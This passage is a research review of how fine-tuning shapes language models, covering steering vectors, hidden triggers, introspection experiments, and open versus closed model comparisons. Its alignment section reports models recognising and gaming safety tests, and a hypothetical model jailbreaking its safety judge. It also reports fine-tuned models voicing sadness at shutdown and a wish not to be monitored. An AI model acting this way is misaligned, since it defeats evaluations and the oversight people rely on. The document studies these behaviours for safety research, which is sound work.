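Training sets the two small matrices A and B; r is the rank and α is a scaling factor. If W has 4,000 rows and 14,000 columns, it has 56 million weights, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 18,000. At rank 1, Ax is a single number and B is a single column, so the adapter can only add a multiple of B, whatever the prompt. This makes it a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

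### One vector for risk, a city or a function

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on four existing tasks: a preference for risk or safety, a preference for risk that appears only after a trigger, a hidden city, and a hidden function. Their adapters had rank 64, so they could have added very different vectors on different prompts. To check, the researchers recorded what each adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet.

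Outside the trigger task, nearly every pair of these vectors lay along the same line, which shows that an adapter with 64 directions available mostly used one. This pairwise comparison ignored the vectors' lengths and whether they pointed in the same or opposite directions, so it doesn't show that the adapter added exactly the same thing everywhere.

The researchers then removed the adapter and added the extracted direction instead. For the function 3x + 2, adding it in early layers worked as well as the adapter, though the results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch worked better, and on the three tasks without a trigger they did at least as well as adapters on the new kinds of question. For cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so it is more like a definition of "City 50337" than a general change to the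 model.

Some of the vectors have a readable meaning. The top ten words that the extracted safety vector made more likely included "lowering", "cautious" and a Chinese word for "reduce". The vector for Tokyo gave only fragments such as "teger" and "URI".

Wang and colleagues propose what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, that the original model already represents the hidden concept and uses that representation in many of its internal processes. Under this hypothesis, training finds a vector that activates the representation, which improves the model's answers to the training questions and to all other questions connected with the concept. If training activates the representation of Tokyo, for example, the model can name the city and answer factual questions about it without having been trained on either task.

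The learned vectors complicate this account. Subtracting the activations for a code name from those for "London" gives a vector that, in early layers, makes the code name stand for London, but the vectors that training found hardly resembled it. Five training runs on the same function also produced vectors quite unlike one another. Evidently many different vectors can lead to the same answers, so training doesn't just copy the real name's representation onto the code name.

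In the trigger task, the researchers always added the vector to the last token, yet the model took risks only when the trigger was present. They suspect that the vector changes the last token's attention queries, which help determine what information it receives from earlier text, and that the changed queries happen to match the trigger. In support of this, the trigger stopped working when they restored the original model's queries.

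Neither adapters nor vectors enabled Gemma to report that it had a trigger, though Betley's models could do so to some extent. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, an earlier forum post on the same experiments, suggests luck or model size as the reason. A commenter proposed that, because admitting to a hidden trigger sounds unsafe, training a model to be safe when the trigger is absent may also teach it to deny having one.

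Adding a single vector is a simple change, but it can set off complex reasoning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by rewarding models on reasoning tasks, and these vectors recovered much of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The last-layer vector mostly made replies more likely to begin with words such as "To" and "Step", which was enough to start reasoning that the model could already do.

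### One direction for each habit

Bozoukov and colleagues extended this work to models that describe their own habits. They put a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, then replaced it with a vector either extracted from the adapter or trained directly. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the habit.

| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
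|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from that adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The rank-1 figures come from the best layer for each task, which inflates them slightly. Even so, very little in a model needs to change for it to learn a habit and describe it. Adapters on every layer did clearly better only on the word game, the most complicated of the habits.

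To find out whether the tasks share a mechanism, Bozoukov and colleagues trained one copy of a model on risk and another on insecure code. The vectors for the two habits were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers removed from the risk vectors whatever they shared with the code vectors, at least 92 percent of the answers about risk were still correct. A vector from one task produced correct descriptions on the other only 10 to 22 percent of the time. They conclude that self-awareness has a separate representation in each domain.

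The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and Gemma's vectors differed from run to run even for a single function. The failure to transfer is more informative, but each vector produces a habit as well as the model's description of it, and there is no obvious reason why a vector that pushes a model towards gambling should also make it call its code insecure. If models have a general ability to report their habits, it may lie in the weights that this training did not change, and none of these tests would detect it there.

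The forum post came closer to separating the model's habit from its description of that habit. Adding the risk vector at each of Gemma's layers in turn showed that roughly the same layers affected the model's choices and its answers about itself. Rewording the questions to remove "you" also made little difference. Both findings suggest that the model answered these questions as questions about risk, with no special process for questions about itself. The researchers agreed with a commenter that this isn't conclusive, because the questions about the model were so similar to the choices it was trained on.

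### Why training links Paris with Java

If training pushes a model towards whatever concept fits the examples, the model should learn false connections as easily as true ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They invented people and assigned each one a fact, such as living in Paris. For 20 percent of the people, the training data also stated a second fact, such as speaking French. The models then had to supply the second fact for everyone else.

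In some versions the second fact was unrelated to the first, such as that everyone in Paris writes code in Java. The table gives the average position of the expected answer when the model ranked ten candidates, with 0 for first place. Five of the ten were the wrong type, such as cities when the question was about a language. A model that ranked the five of the right type first, but in random order, would average 2.

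| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

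All five models learned the real connection almost perfectly. They also learned most of the arbitrary ones to some degree, with 17 of the 20 scores below 2. As few as four examples of each pairing were enough. Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary cases hallucination, which is a little harsh, because someone who knew only that four Parisians all used Java might reasonably guess that a fifth did too.

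One proposed explanation for this comes from analysing a transformer with a single layer. Its score for an answer a, given a person s and a relation r such as "speaks", is W(a, s) + W(a, r). W(a, r) favours languages in general over cities, so the choice of a particular language depends on W(a, s).

Suppose the training data contains three facts: Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French, and Raul lives in Paris. The only other city is Tokyo, and the only other language is Japanese. The table shows how strongly W favours Paris over Tokyo and French over Japanese for each person, scaled so that training requires a margin of 1.

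| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris over Tokyo | 1 | 1 |
| French over Japanese | 1 | x |

The data doesn't constrain x, so any value fits. Among the solutions that fit, training tends towards one with small weights, and what counts as small depends on how the network stores W. If it stores W as one matrix, training minimises the sum of the squared entries, 3 + x². This sum is smallest at x = 0, where the model can't predict which language Raul speaks.

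Real transformers store W as the product of two matrices, called the output and value matrices. Keeping the weights in both of them small amounts to minimising a different quantity, the nuclear norm of W. For this table it equals

√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|).

This is about 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where Raul speaks French as surely as Alice does. When W is a product, Alice and Raul can share one component that represents "Paris and French". A separate profile for Raul would need a second component and more weight.

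If there are four people like Raul for every Alice, as in the experiment with the five models, the minimum moves to x = 0.5, which still favours French. Huang and colleagues prove that the margin is at least the smaller of √(m/n) and 1, where m people have both facts in the training data and n have only the first. The margin is therefore above zero whenever m is at least 1, which explains why a few examples are enough. The argument does not depend on why Parisians speak French, so it applies equally to Java.

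They also trained both versions of the one-layer network on 80 people, a quarter of whom had both facts. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with two matrices gave the right second facts for the other 60 people. The proof for that version assumes a one-layer network that always attends equally to the person and the relation, while real models have many layers. It also covers only links between two stated facts about the same person, a simpler problem than finding a city from its distances.

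### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can also use steering vectors to test whether a model can report on its internal state, because they control that state. Lindsey did this with Anthropic's closed Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations when it was asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its activity, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about.

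At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

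Noticing an injected concept and identifying it seem to be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on the open-weight models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the researchers injected concepts at the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54 percent of coherent replies, but its rate of correct identification was no higher than 14 percent at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Qwen seems to have detected something unusual and then guessed the concept.

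The controls also showed that injection can make a model agree with strange claims. At one setting where the main test worked well, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it could feel that it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the effect remains, but some of the "yes" answers probably reflect confusion.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features in the later layers push the model to answer "No". An injected vector activates many earlier features, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, and together these suppress the "No" features. Resetting the most important "No" features to their normal activity cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

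Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily noticed concepts and subtracted one concept's vector from the other's. For 23 percent of the pairs, adding the resulting vector triggered a report, and so did adding its exact opposite. A single direction meaning "yes" can't fully explain this, because then at most one of the two could trigger a report.

The ability to detect injections reliably came from later training. The base version of Gemma, before it was trained as an assistant, gave false positives in 42 percent of trials without an injection. In OLMo, whose developers publish each stage of training, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and fine-tuning on the better replies alone did not produce it.

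The default test also understates what models can do. A single vector trained on 400 concepts raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points on 100 new concepts, with no false alarms. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned open-weight models for the task and reached up to 95.5 percent detection and 71.2 percent identification on new concepts.

Lindsey connects his tests to fine-tuned habits, arguing that if a steering vector alone can make Gemma describe itself as risk-seeking, the description must come at least partly from an introspective mechanism like the one in his tests. The comparison seems to fit identification better than detection, because a model can answer "risk" just because the vector steers it toward that word, as a model with an injected "bread" vector tends to talk about bread. The questions about risk don't require the model to notice that its internal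 state is unusual.

### A shift or an inference

A shift towards a familiar concept probably explains most of the taste for risk. The vector is interpretable, it works on unrelated text, and it affects choices and self-descriptions in the same layers.

Hidden cities are a harder case because the vector describes only the result of training. Gemma learned a vector that made it answer as if the unnamed city were Tokyo. Finding that vector required combining evidence from many examples, as an inference does. But training did this by adjusting the weights, and no experiment shows the model itself considering candidates and ruling them out. "Inference carried out over training" is a fair description of the whole process, provided it doesn't suggest that the model deliberated.

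Explaining several of the results takes more than one vector. GPT-3.5's 19 functions and GPT-4o's 100 characters would require at least a separate vector for each name. The mixture of two unnamed functions has no name to attach a vector to, and Gemma's four tasks did not include it.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models trained on insecure code with the original models while both play a variety of characters. The trained models' activations varied along fewer directions, especially in the final layers. Adding the same vector to every activation can't directly cause this, because it shifts them all equally and leaves their variation unchanged. A vector added in an earlier layer could still cause it through its effect on the layers that follow.

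### How far this applies to closed models

Unlike GPT-3.5, Gemma almost never inferred cities or functions when it had adapters on every layer. The vectors that worked on Gemma were in layers the researchers had selected. These results show that one vector can be enough, but given the difference between the models, GPT-3.5 may have learned the same thing in another way.

OpenAI's researchers can examine the internal activations of its closed models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or wrong advice, which made it harmful in unrelated conversations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction, and looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one normally responds to the speech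 of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model harmful, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned versions made them less harmful.

This is the best evidence that the simple account extends to a closed model, but more than one direction was involved. The researchers found ten features with a strong effect, several of them related to sarcasm. Different training files activated different combinations, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern from any single feature. Open-weight models look similar. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changed only 7 to 27 percent of features, that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total change, and that features related to sarcasm and role-play were among those that grew stronger.

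Other work also points to shared directions. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, an earlier study found that models made harmful by different training files converge on similar internal representations, and that a direction taken from one model can remove the harmful behaviour in another. However, the GPT-4o study examined harmful behaviour, not how GPT-4o describes its own habits or how GPT-3.5 came to identify City 50337 as Paris.

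## What the closed models showed that open models did not

Nearly every effect that researchers have found in fine-tuned closed models has also appeared in at least one open-weight model, and some of those open models are small. The effect is sometimes stronger in the closed models, but in several experiments it is stronger in the open ones. The table compares the main results, but the models in a row often differed in training data, settings or exact questions, so small differences between their results mean little.

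| Effect | Closed models | Open-weight models | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a chatbot's description | GPT-3 175B: 37% | LLaMA-1 13B: 23%; 7B: 22% | Berglund and colleagues |
| Shift caused by descriptions of teachers | GPT-3 175B: 0.52 | Llama-2 7B: 1.46; 13B: 0.99 | Meinke and Evans |
| Joining two invented facts silently | GPT-4o: chance | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B: chance | Balesni and colleagues |
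| Naming a hidden city or function | GPT-3.5: often | Gemma 3 12B: often, with an adapter on one layer | *Connecting the Dots*; Wang and colleagues |
| Learning variables from odd and even sums | GPT-3.5: 80%; GPT-4: higher | Llama 3 8B and 70B: above baseline | *Connecting the Dots* |
| Describing a trained habit | GPT-4.1: self-ratings broadly follow behaviour | Gemma 2 9B: 100% on risk; Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B: 82% on insecure code | Vaugrante and colleagues; Bozoukov and colleagues |
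| Reporting random preference weights | GPT-4o: correlation of 0.54 | Qwen3 32B: 0.83 in a long training run | Plunkett and colleagues; Atkinson and colleagues |
| Reporting a hidden trigger | Betley's models: to some extent | Gemma 3 12B: no | Wang and colleagues |
| Predicting itself better than another model can | GPT-4o: by 12.8 points; GPT-3.5: by 0.8 | Llama 3.1 70B: by 16.7 points | Binder and colleagues |

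The row on hidden triggers is the only one where closed models succeeded and open ones failed. Gemma learned the triggered behavior almost perfectly, but its answers about whether it had a trigger were less accurate than before training. This is one failure by one model with 12 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger open models.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same training files

*Connecting the Dots* offers the nearest thing to a controlled comparison between a weaker and a stronger closed model. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same data with the same settings for four of their five tasks, leaving out the named functions because training GPT-4 on them would have cost too much. GPT-4 had the higher average score on all four. (A sentence in an appendix gives GPT-3.5 the better scores, but it contradicts the rest of the paper and is probably a slip.)

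GPT-4 might have done better than GPT-3.5 only because it learned the training task better, so the researchers tested both models on new examples of that task. On the cities, the typical error in distance was about 280 km for GPT-3.5 and about 180 km for GPT-4. On the coins, the odd-and-even sums and the unnamed functions, GPT-4 was no better at the training task but still did better on the questions that depended on the hidden values.

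Some of that lead probably comes from being better at using a hidden value, not at inferring it. In one coin question, the model must bet either 25 or 75 on heads. If p is the chance of heads, the expected gain from a stake s is

s · (2p − 1).

For a coin with p = 0.8, the larger bet gains 45 on average and the smaller one 15, and for a coin with p = 0.2 they lose the same amounts. A model that has learned the coin's bias still has to work out which bet to make. The researchers attribute part of GPT-4's advantage on the coins to better general reasoning. This fits their finding that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 when asked for the bias itself.

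On the sums, the researchers counted only valid answers, so that replies of the wrong kind, such as a number instead of "True", would not distort the comparison. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, the wrong one 0.2 and invalid replies 0.2 would score 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. GPT-4 was still ahead, so following the format better did not fully explain its advantage.

The same settings may have trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differently, because the undisclosed base learning rate may differ between the two models. The researchers chose the settings in trials on GPT-3.5, which if anything should have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. They also did fewer runs with GPT-4, five against ten on the cities and sums tasks and eight against 24 on the coins task. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4 was better at these tasks, but it can't show that size was the reason.

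### What Llama and other open models could do

The same researchers repeated the odd-and-even sums on Llama 3, training ten copies each of the versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. Both versions beat the baseline, but neither was consistently better than the other. The smaller one was better at stating a variable's value when asked directly, and the larger one was better at using the value, for instance to decide which of two words a program prints.

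The researchers trained Llama on 384,000 examples, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 32,000. Llama may have needed that many, or fewer may have been enough. The result shows that the ability isn't unique to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show that Llama can learn it from as few examples.

In the self-prediction experiments, the main divide was between weaker and stronger models, not between closed and open ones. GPT-4, GPT-4o and the open Llama 70B had clear advantages in predicting themselves. GPT-3.5's advantage of 0.8 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but tiny. Its predictions also tracked changes in its own behaviour less closely than those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o did. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 is too weak to work out an answer and then a property of that answer without writing out the intermediate steps.

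Each model's lead over the other in self-prediction depends partly on how well the other predicts it, so Llama's lead of 16.7 points over GPT-4o doesn't mean that Llama has better self-knowledge. Before any training in self-prediction, only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly. The benefits of training for calibration were also clearer across different kinds of question in GPT-4o than in Llama.

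*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that a much smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, can predict its own words without any training on questions about itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 prompts to produce arbitrary labels as the first or second word of its reply. When asked what that word would be, it learned to give the right label. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that had only linked each prompt to its label could pass by repeating the label. Binder and colleagues asked for properties such as the second letter to avoid this problem. The test was also easier because Qwen's output was restricted to the 50 possible labels.

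### Size within one family of models

Comparing models of different sizes within one family gives better evidence about scale than comparing GPT-3.5 with Llama, because models in a family usually have more in common. In these comparisons, the effect of size depends heavily on the task. Among the Qwen3 models, only the largest began to report its trained preferences accurately, but larger models were no better at describing a habit when the question didn't name it. Larger GPT-3 models were better at acting on chatbot descriptions, but no better on reversed facts.

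Blandfort and Pawar looked for an effect of scale in newer models that they had not fine-tuned. They compared six small and mid-sized models with three large ones: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. The correlation between what models said about themselves and what they did was 0.02 higher for the large models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The large models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general. The researchers had chosen their prompts using the smaller models, but a separate check suggested that choosing new prompts for each large model would have made little difference.

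These results make it unlikely that self-knowledge simply grows with a model's general ability. They don't show whether fine-tuning would bring out a larger difference, as it did for the preference weights in Qwen3.

### Why large open models might respond more weakly

The best evidence that closed models respond more strongly is informal. James Chua, a co-author of *Looking Inward*, wrote in a 2026 forum discussion that generalisation experiments of this kind tend to give weaker results on Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters and on a DeepSeek model with 671 billion. He was discussing *Consciousness Cluster*, which trained GPT-4.1 and two open models to claim consciousness and also found weaker effects in the open models. Chua gave no figures for the earlier attempts, but he has worked on several such experiments, so his impression deserves some weight.

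Total size is an unlikely explanation, because these models are large and Chua saw little difference between the two Qwen models in early trials, although one is nearly eight times the size of the other. But all three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The smaller Qwen model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights, the larger uses about 22 billion of 235 billion, and DeepSeek uses about 37 billion of 671 billion. OpenAI doesn't publish comparable figures for GPT-4.1, so computation per token could still explain part of the difference between it and the open models.

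Earlier training seems a more promising explanation. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can affect other subjects only through associations the model already has, which depend on its pretraining data and how its developer turned it into an assistant. Chua thinks it reasonable to say that GPT-4.1's new preferences came from its pretraining data. He also suggests that differences between models could be accidental or result from what developers trained into them.

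Training models to reason in writing may be another obstacle. Chua considered using Kimi, an open model with a trillion weights, but decided not to because fine-tuning a reasoning model on short conversations disrupts its reasoning. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 can also reason in writing, but GPT-4.1 was not built to, so short training replies might suit it better. No experiment seems to have isolated this effect.

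The tuning method can determine whether a model succeeds. Gemma 3 12B learned the hidden cities and functions only when the adapter was on a single layer, and the best layer varied by task, from layer 2 for the function 3x + 2 to layer 15 for Tokyo and layer 22 for attitudes to risk. Wang and colleagues suspect that training only one layer prevents overfitting. Someone who had tried only adapters on every layer would have concluded that Gemma couldn't learn the cities and functions. OpenAI's fine-tuning service might use a method that happens to suit these tasks.

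Other settings may need adjusting for each model and task. For adapters on every layer, Bozoukov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00003 on insecure code and 0.0005 on the word game, which is almost 17 times higher. If a researcher applies a GPT-4.1 training recipe to Qwen, the results may reflect how well the recipe suits Qwen.

The training text may also suit one model better than another. When Chua replaced the training replies with ones a model had written itself, keeping the settings and number of examples the same, the effect became much stronger. He suspects this was because the new replies were longer and contained more about consciousness and emotions.

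Chance adds to the uncertainty. In one experiment from *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, GPT-4.1 had to extend a hidden rule to US presidents left out of the training file. In successful runs, its accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the file. In other runs it stayed near chance, although training looked much the same in both groups. (Chance appears as 0.83 in OpenAI's accuracy figures for two-way choices. Chua explains that the service also counts two extra tokens, which a trained model gets right, so the average is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/3.)

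Results vary so much between runs that a few failures on an open model are weak evidence that it can't do the task. If each run has a one-in-three chance of success, three runs will all fail about 30 percent of the time.

Developing these experiments on one model also favours that model. *Connecting the Dots* used tasks chosen specifically to demonstrate the ability, and it used famous cities because GPT-3.5 had trouble identifying less famous ones. If a team keeps only the datasets that produce a strong effect in GPT-4.1, the effect will tend to look weaker in any other model, even an equally capable one. A fairer comparison would develop half the datasets on an open model and half on a closed one, then tune the settings and run many seeds for both models.

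### First, stronger or only in closed models

Some of the effects appeared first in closed models. *Connecting the Dots* reported that GPT-3.5 could infer hidden cities and functions the year before Wang and colleagues studied this in Gemma. But the earliest work on learning outside the prompt, by Krasheninnikov and co-workers, used the open Pythia, and *Looking Inward* reported its results for GPT-4o and Llama together. Researchers may also have used closed models first more for convenience than for the models' ability, since OpenAI's service let them train a strong model without running it themselves.

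There is some evidence, mainly Chua's experience with GPT-4.1, that the effects are stronger in closed models, but this isn't true in general. Llama-2 responded more strongly than GPT-3 to descriptions of teachers, and Qwen3 32B eventually reported its preference weights more accurately than GPT-4o had after its initial training on choices. GPT-3's better score on the chatbots may just be due to its much greater size.

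Most of the evidence suggests that the effects also occur in open models. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* ran its main experiments on GPT-4.1 and reproduced a selection of them on a range of open models, so those results are probably not a quirk of GPT-4.1. The question remains open for a few effects. Gemma, an open model, failed to report its trigger, and there appear to be no published tests on open models of the biased coins, the unnamed pair of functions, or GPT-4o's ability to recognise itself as Pangolin from its German replies.

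Researchers can no longer rerun many of the original closed-model experiments. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for removal on 23 October 2026, so researchers cannot repeat the comparison in *Connecting the Dots*. The version of GPT-4o used in *Looking Inward* was due to shut down the same day. OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new customers in May 2026, and in July it stopped accepting them from customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and their existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the underlying model. As of August 2026, OpenAI had set no retirement date for the full-sized GPT-4.1. It normally gives at least six months' notice, so experimenters should be able to question their fine-tuned copies until at least February 2027.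 They can't download those copies, whereas Chua has said he is uploading the weights of his trained open models for others to test.

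## What follows for alignment when models learn about themselves from training

Much of the fine-tuning work began with worries about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. One worry was that a model might work out a dangerous fact that its developer deleted from the training data. Another was that it might read about a safety test and use that knowledge to pass. Later experiments tested whether teaching a model one thing about itself changes its other preferences, and whether auditors can use a model's description of its own habits.

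### Deleting a dangerous fact

Training data can include text that would help someone make a biological weapon, and one safeguard is to delete such text before training. The argument in *Connecting the Dots* against relying on this has four steps:

1. A developer deletes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact.
2. The remaining documents, such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols, still imply the fact when taken together.
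3. Training leads the model to combine these hints and store the fact.
4. The model can then use the fact without writing out how it got there.

If all this holds, a developer could search the whole dataset and read all of the model's written reasoning without discovering that the model has learned the fact.

The experiments on hidden cities and functions show that a model can combine hints from its training data and use the result, at least for simple facts, but not that ordinary documents imply dangerous facts. The researchers knew that their hints were sufficient, because a city's distances from enough other cities determine its location. Nobody has shown that harmless laboratory protocols contain enough information to infer the recipe for a weapon. Some technical facts can be learned only from experiments, so no model can infer them from related text, however capable it is.

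The researchers doubted that the models of 2024 could handle realistic cases. Models have improved a lot since, so that judgement is less reassuring now, though GPT-4.1 was still unreliable at inferring a hidden rule.

Developers can also delete more than the argument assumes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which rigorous filtering left models deeply ignorant of the targeted technical topics. Deleting a whole topic removes many of the hints along with the fact, though it also removes harmless knowledge. Deletion therefore still seems worthwhile, but developers should test the trained model as well as search the data to check that it worked.

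A model that can reason in writing and search the web might also find the hints and combine them when a user asks. This is probably easier for current models than silent inference during training, but unlike silent inference, it leaves a record that a monitor can read.

### Reading about tests and recognising one

Training data also contains a lot of text about AI, including papers that describe safety tests and the code that runs them. Berglund and colleagues were concerned about a model that connects this material with its own situation. They call a model situationally aware if

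1. it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it,
2. it can recognise which of these stages it is currently in, and
3. this knowledge is self-locating, meaning that the model knows it applies to itself.

They explain self-locating knowledge by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. The story says that Pitt must take a daily medication for a severe health problem. This is vital information about himself, but he won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know how a safety test works and which answers score well, but not use this knowledge while taking the test.

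A model that makes the connection and passes a test it has read about may still behave differently after release if its goals differ from its developer's. A developer who underestimates what the model knows sees only a good score and doesn't realize the test has failed. In one hypothetical example, a second model scores the first model's answers for safety. The first model has read about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and writes one into its reply to get a high score.

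The chatbot experiments support only part of this argument. They show that a model can act on a description it has read, and that the description can help it find a hidden reward in later training. But in most of the tests the prompt named the chatbot the model should answer as, so the model didn't have to work out that a description applied to it. GPT-4o came closer to doing this when it called itself Pangolin after replying in German, but it failed with the other two chatbots. Berglund and colleagues also didn't test for harmful goals or long-term planning, which the most dangerous version of the argument requires.

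Berglund and colleagues thought that GPT-3, before any chat training, had at best weak situational awareness. Pretraining teaches a model a lot about language models, but it rewards the model for predicting human text, not for making true statements about itself. Training on human feedback rewards such statements, though it is unclear how much new knowledge a model gains at that stage. Berglund and colleagues considered it plausible that self-locating knowledge would eventually emerge in pretraining, because it would make the model's internal picture of the world more accurate. They suggested that self-locating knowledge might be harder to control if it emerged this way.

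### Current models often suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This result doesn't show why. The model may have read about such tests in pretraining, met similar artificial tasks in later training, or noticed something implausible in the prompt. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to train one copy of the model with documents about testing and another without them, and only Anthropic could do that with Mythos.

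Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) may describe the nearest real case to the one Berglund and colleagues feared. The model sometimes recognised a public test and decrypted its answers. However, the test involves searching the web, so the model could have learned about the test that way rather than in training.

Open-weight models can also recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is open-weight, so outside researchers can study what happens inside it when it suspects a test.

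A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure whether this suspicion affects behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice. Anthropic found that it had in 43 percent of the conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

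*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, OpenAI) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models worked on long tasks and had to respond appropriately to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. These models seem to have done badly on tests partly because they misjudged what the tests were for.

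peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a different pattern in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work and a single task, but it does suggest that a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

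In the experiments at OpenAI and on Fable, the prompt contained the information about the test, so the results show what a model does once it has that information, but not whether it would recall the information from training.

### Training GPT-4.1 to claim consciousness

Developers also decide what a model learns to say about itself, and training it to claim one trait may affect others. In *Consciousness Cluster*, James Chua and his co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious or having feelings, on 600 short questions and answers in which it claims both while still identifying as an AI. They then tested the model for 20 preferences that the training data never mentioned.

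The trained model's answers sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. They also included claims that it wanted persistent memory, deserved moral consideration, and didn't want anyone to monitor its reasoning. Its answers changed most on self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its thoughts. There was no clear change in its answers about safety testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, or about wanting a physical body.

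These changes might be a side effect of any training in which a model describes itself. To test this, the researchers trained other versions of GPT-4.1 to say that they were toasters or that they were not conscious, and the changes were broad compared with these baselines. A version trained to say that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one trained to say that it was a conscious AI, which is some evidence that the latter was not simply answering as a human would. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed in the same directions, but more weakly.

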